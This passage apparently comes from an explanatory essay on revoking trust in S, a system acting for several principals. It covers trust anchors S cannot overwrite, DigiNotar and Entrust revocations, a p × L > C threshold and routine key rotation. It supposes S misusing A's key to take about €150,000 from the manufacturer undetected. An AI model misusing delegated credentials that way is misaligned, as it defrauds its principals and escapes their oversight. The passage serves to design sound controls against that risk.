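The trust anchors that matter are the ones S can't overwrite: the bank's copy of A's public key, the office computers' copies of the root key that approves software, and the owner's key in each server's security chip. Anyone who stores an anchor on their own machine can delete it without S's permission. Anyone who relies on S's own credentials should be able to do the same, so a supplier that accepts messages from S should keep its own copy of S's public key instead of looking it up on the cluster each time.

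The power to revoke can also be abused. Browser makers can put a certificate authority out of business, and a competitor with that power over A would be tempted to use it. But each browser maker decides only for its own users. The principals could follow the same rule, so that each can withdraw its own agent's trust in S at any time, while removing S from the whole cluster would require two of the three principals to agree.

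### What revocation costs

The people a revocation disrupts are often not the ones who decide on it. Dutch public bodies used DigiNotar's certificates for vehicle registration, property records and citizen logins. DigiNotar's government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, 25 days after the government publicly withdrew its trust. Most of the others were revoked on 1 November. Even then, the tax administration kept its certificates, after adding other safeguards and accepting the remaining risk. Investigators also had to leave two servers unexamined because the tax and customs service could not do without them.

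Microsoft's old key survived for a similar reason. To avoid another outage, Microsoft left in use a seven-year-old key that could open government mailboxes.

A simple calculation shows why the cost matters. If p is the probability that someone is misusing a key, L the loss that revoking it would prevent, and C the cost of revoking it, then revocation is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

With the €5,000 daily limit and monthly checks described earlier, S could take about €150,000 from the manufacturer before anyone noticed. If revoking A's key means paying suppliers by hand for a week, at a cost of €30,000, the manufacturer should wait until it thinks the chance of a compromise is at least 20 per cent. If the bank already has a spare key for A on file and switching to it costs €1,500, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

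An outside log can also make revocation less disruptive. DigiNotar's customers lost all their certificates because nobody could tell a genuine one from a later imitation. Dated receipts from independent logs let a browser maker reject only the certificates an authority issued after a certain day. Chrome did this in 2024 with Entrust, another certificate authority, whose existing certificates kept working until they expired. If the manufacturer suspected S of misusing A's key since 1 March, its bank could likewise honour standing orders logged before that date and hold back the rest.

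The manufacturer should also change A's key regularly, even when nothing is wrong, as the board recommends for cloud companies. The first change will probably break something, perhaps a forgotten program in which a supplier stored the old key. It is better to discover this during a routine change than on the day the manufacturer has to stop trusting S.
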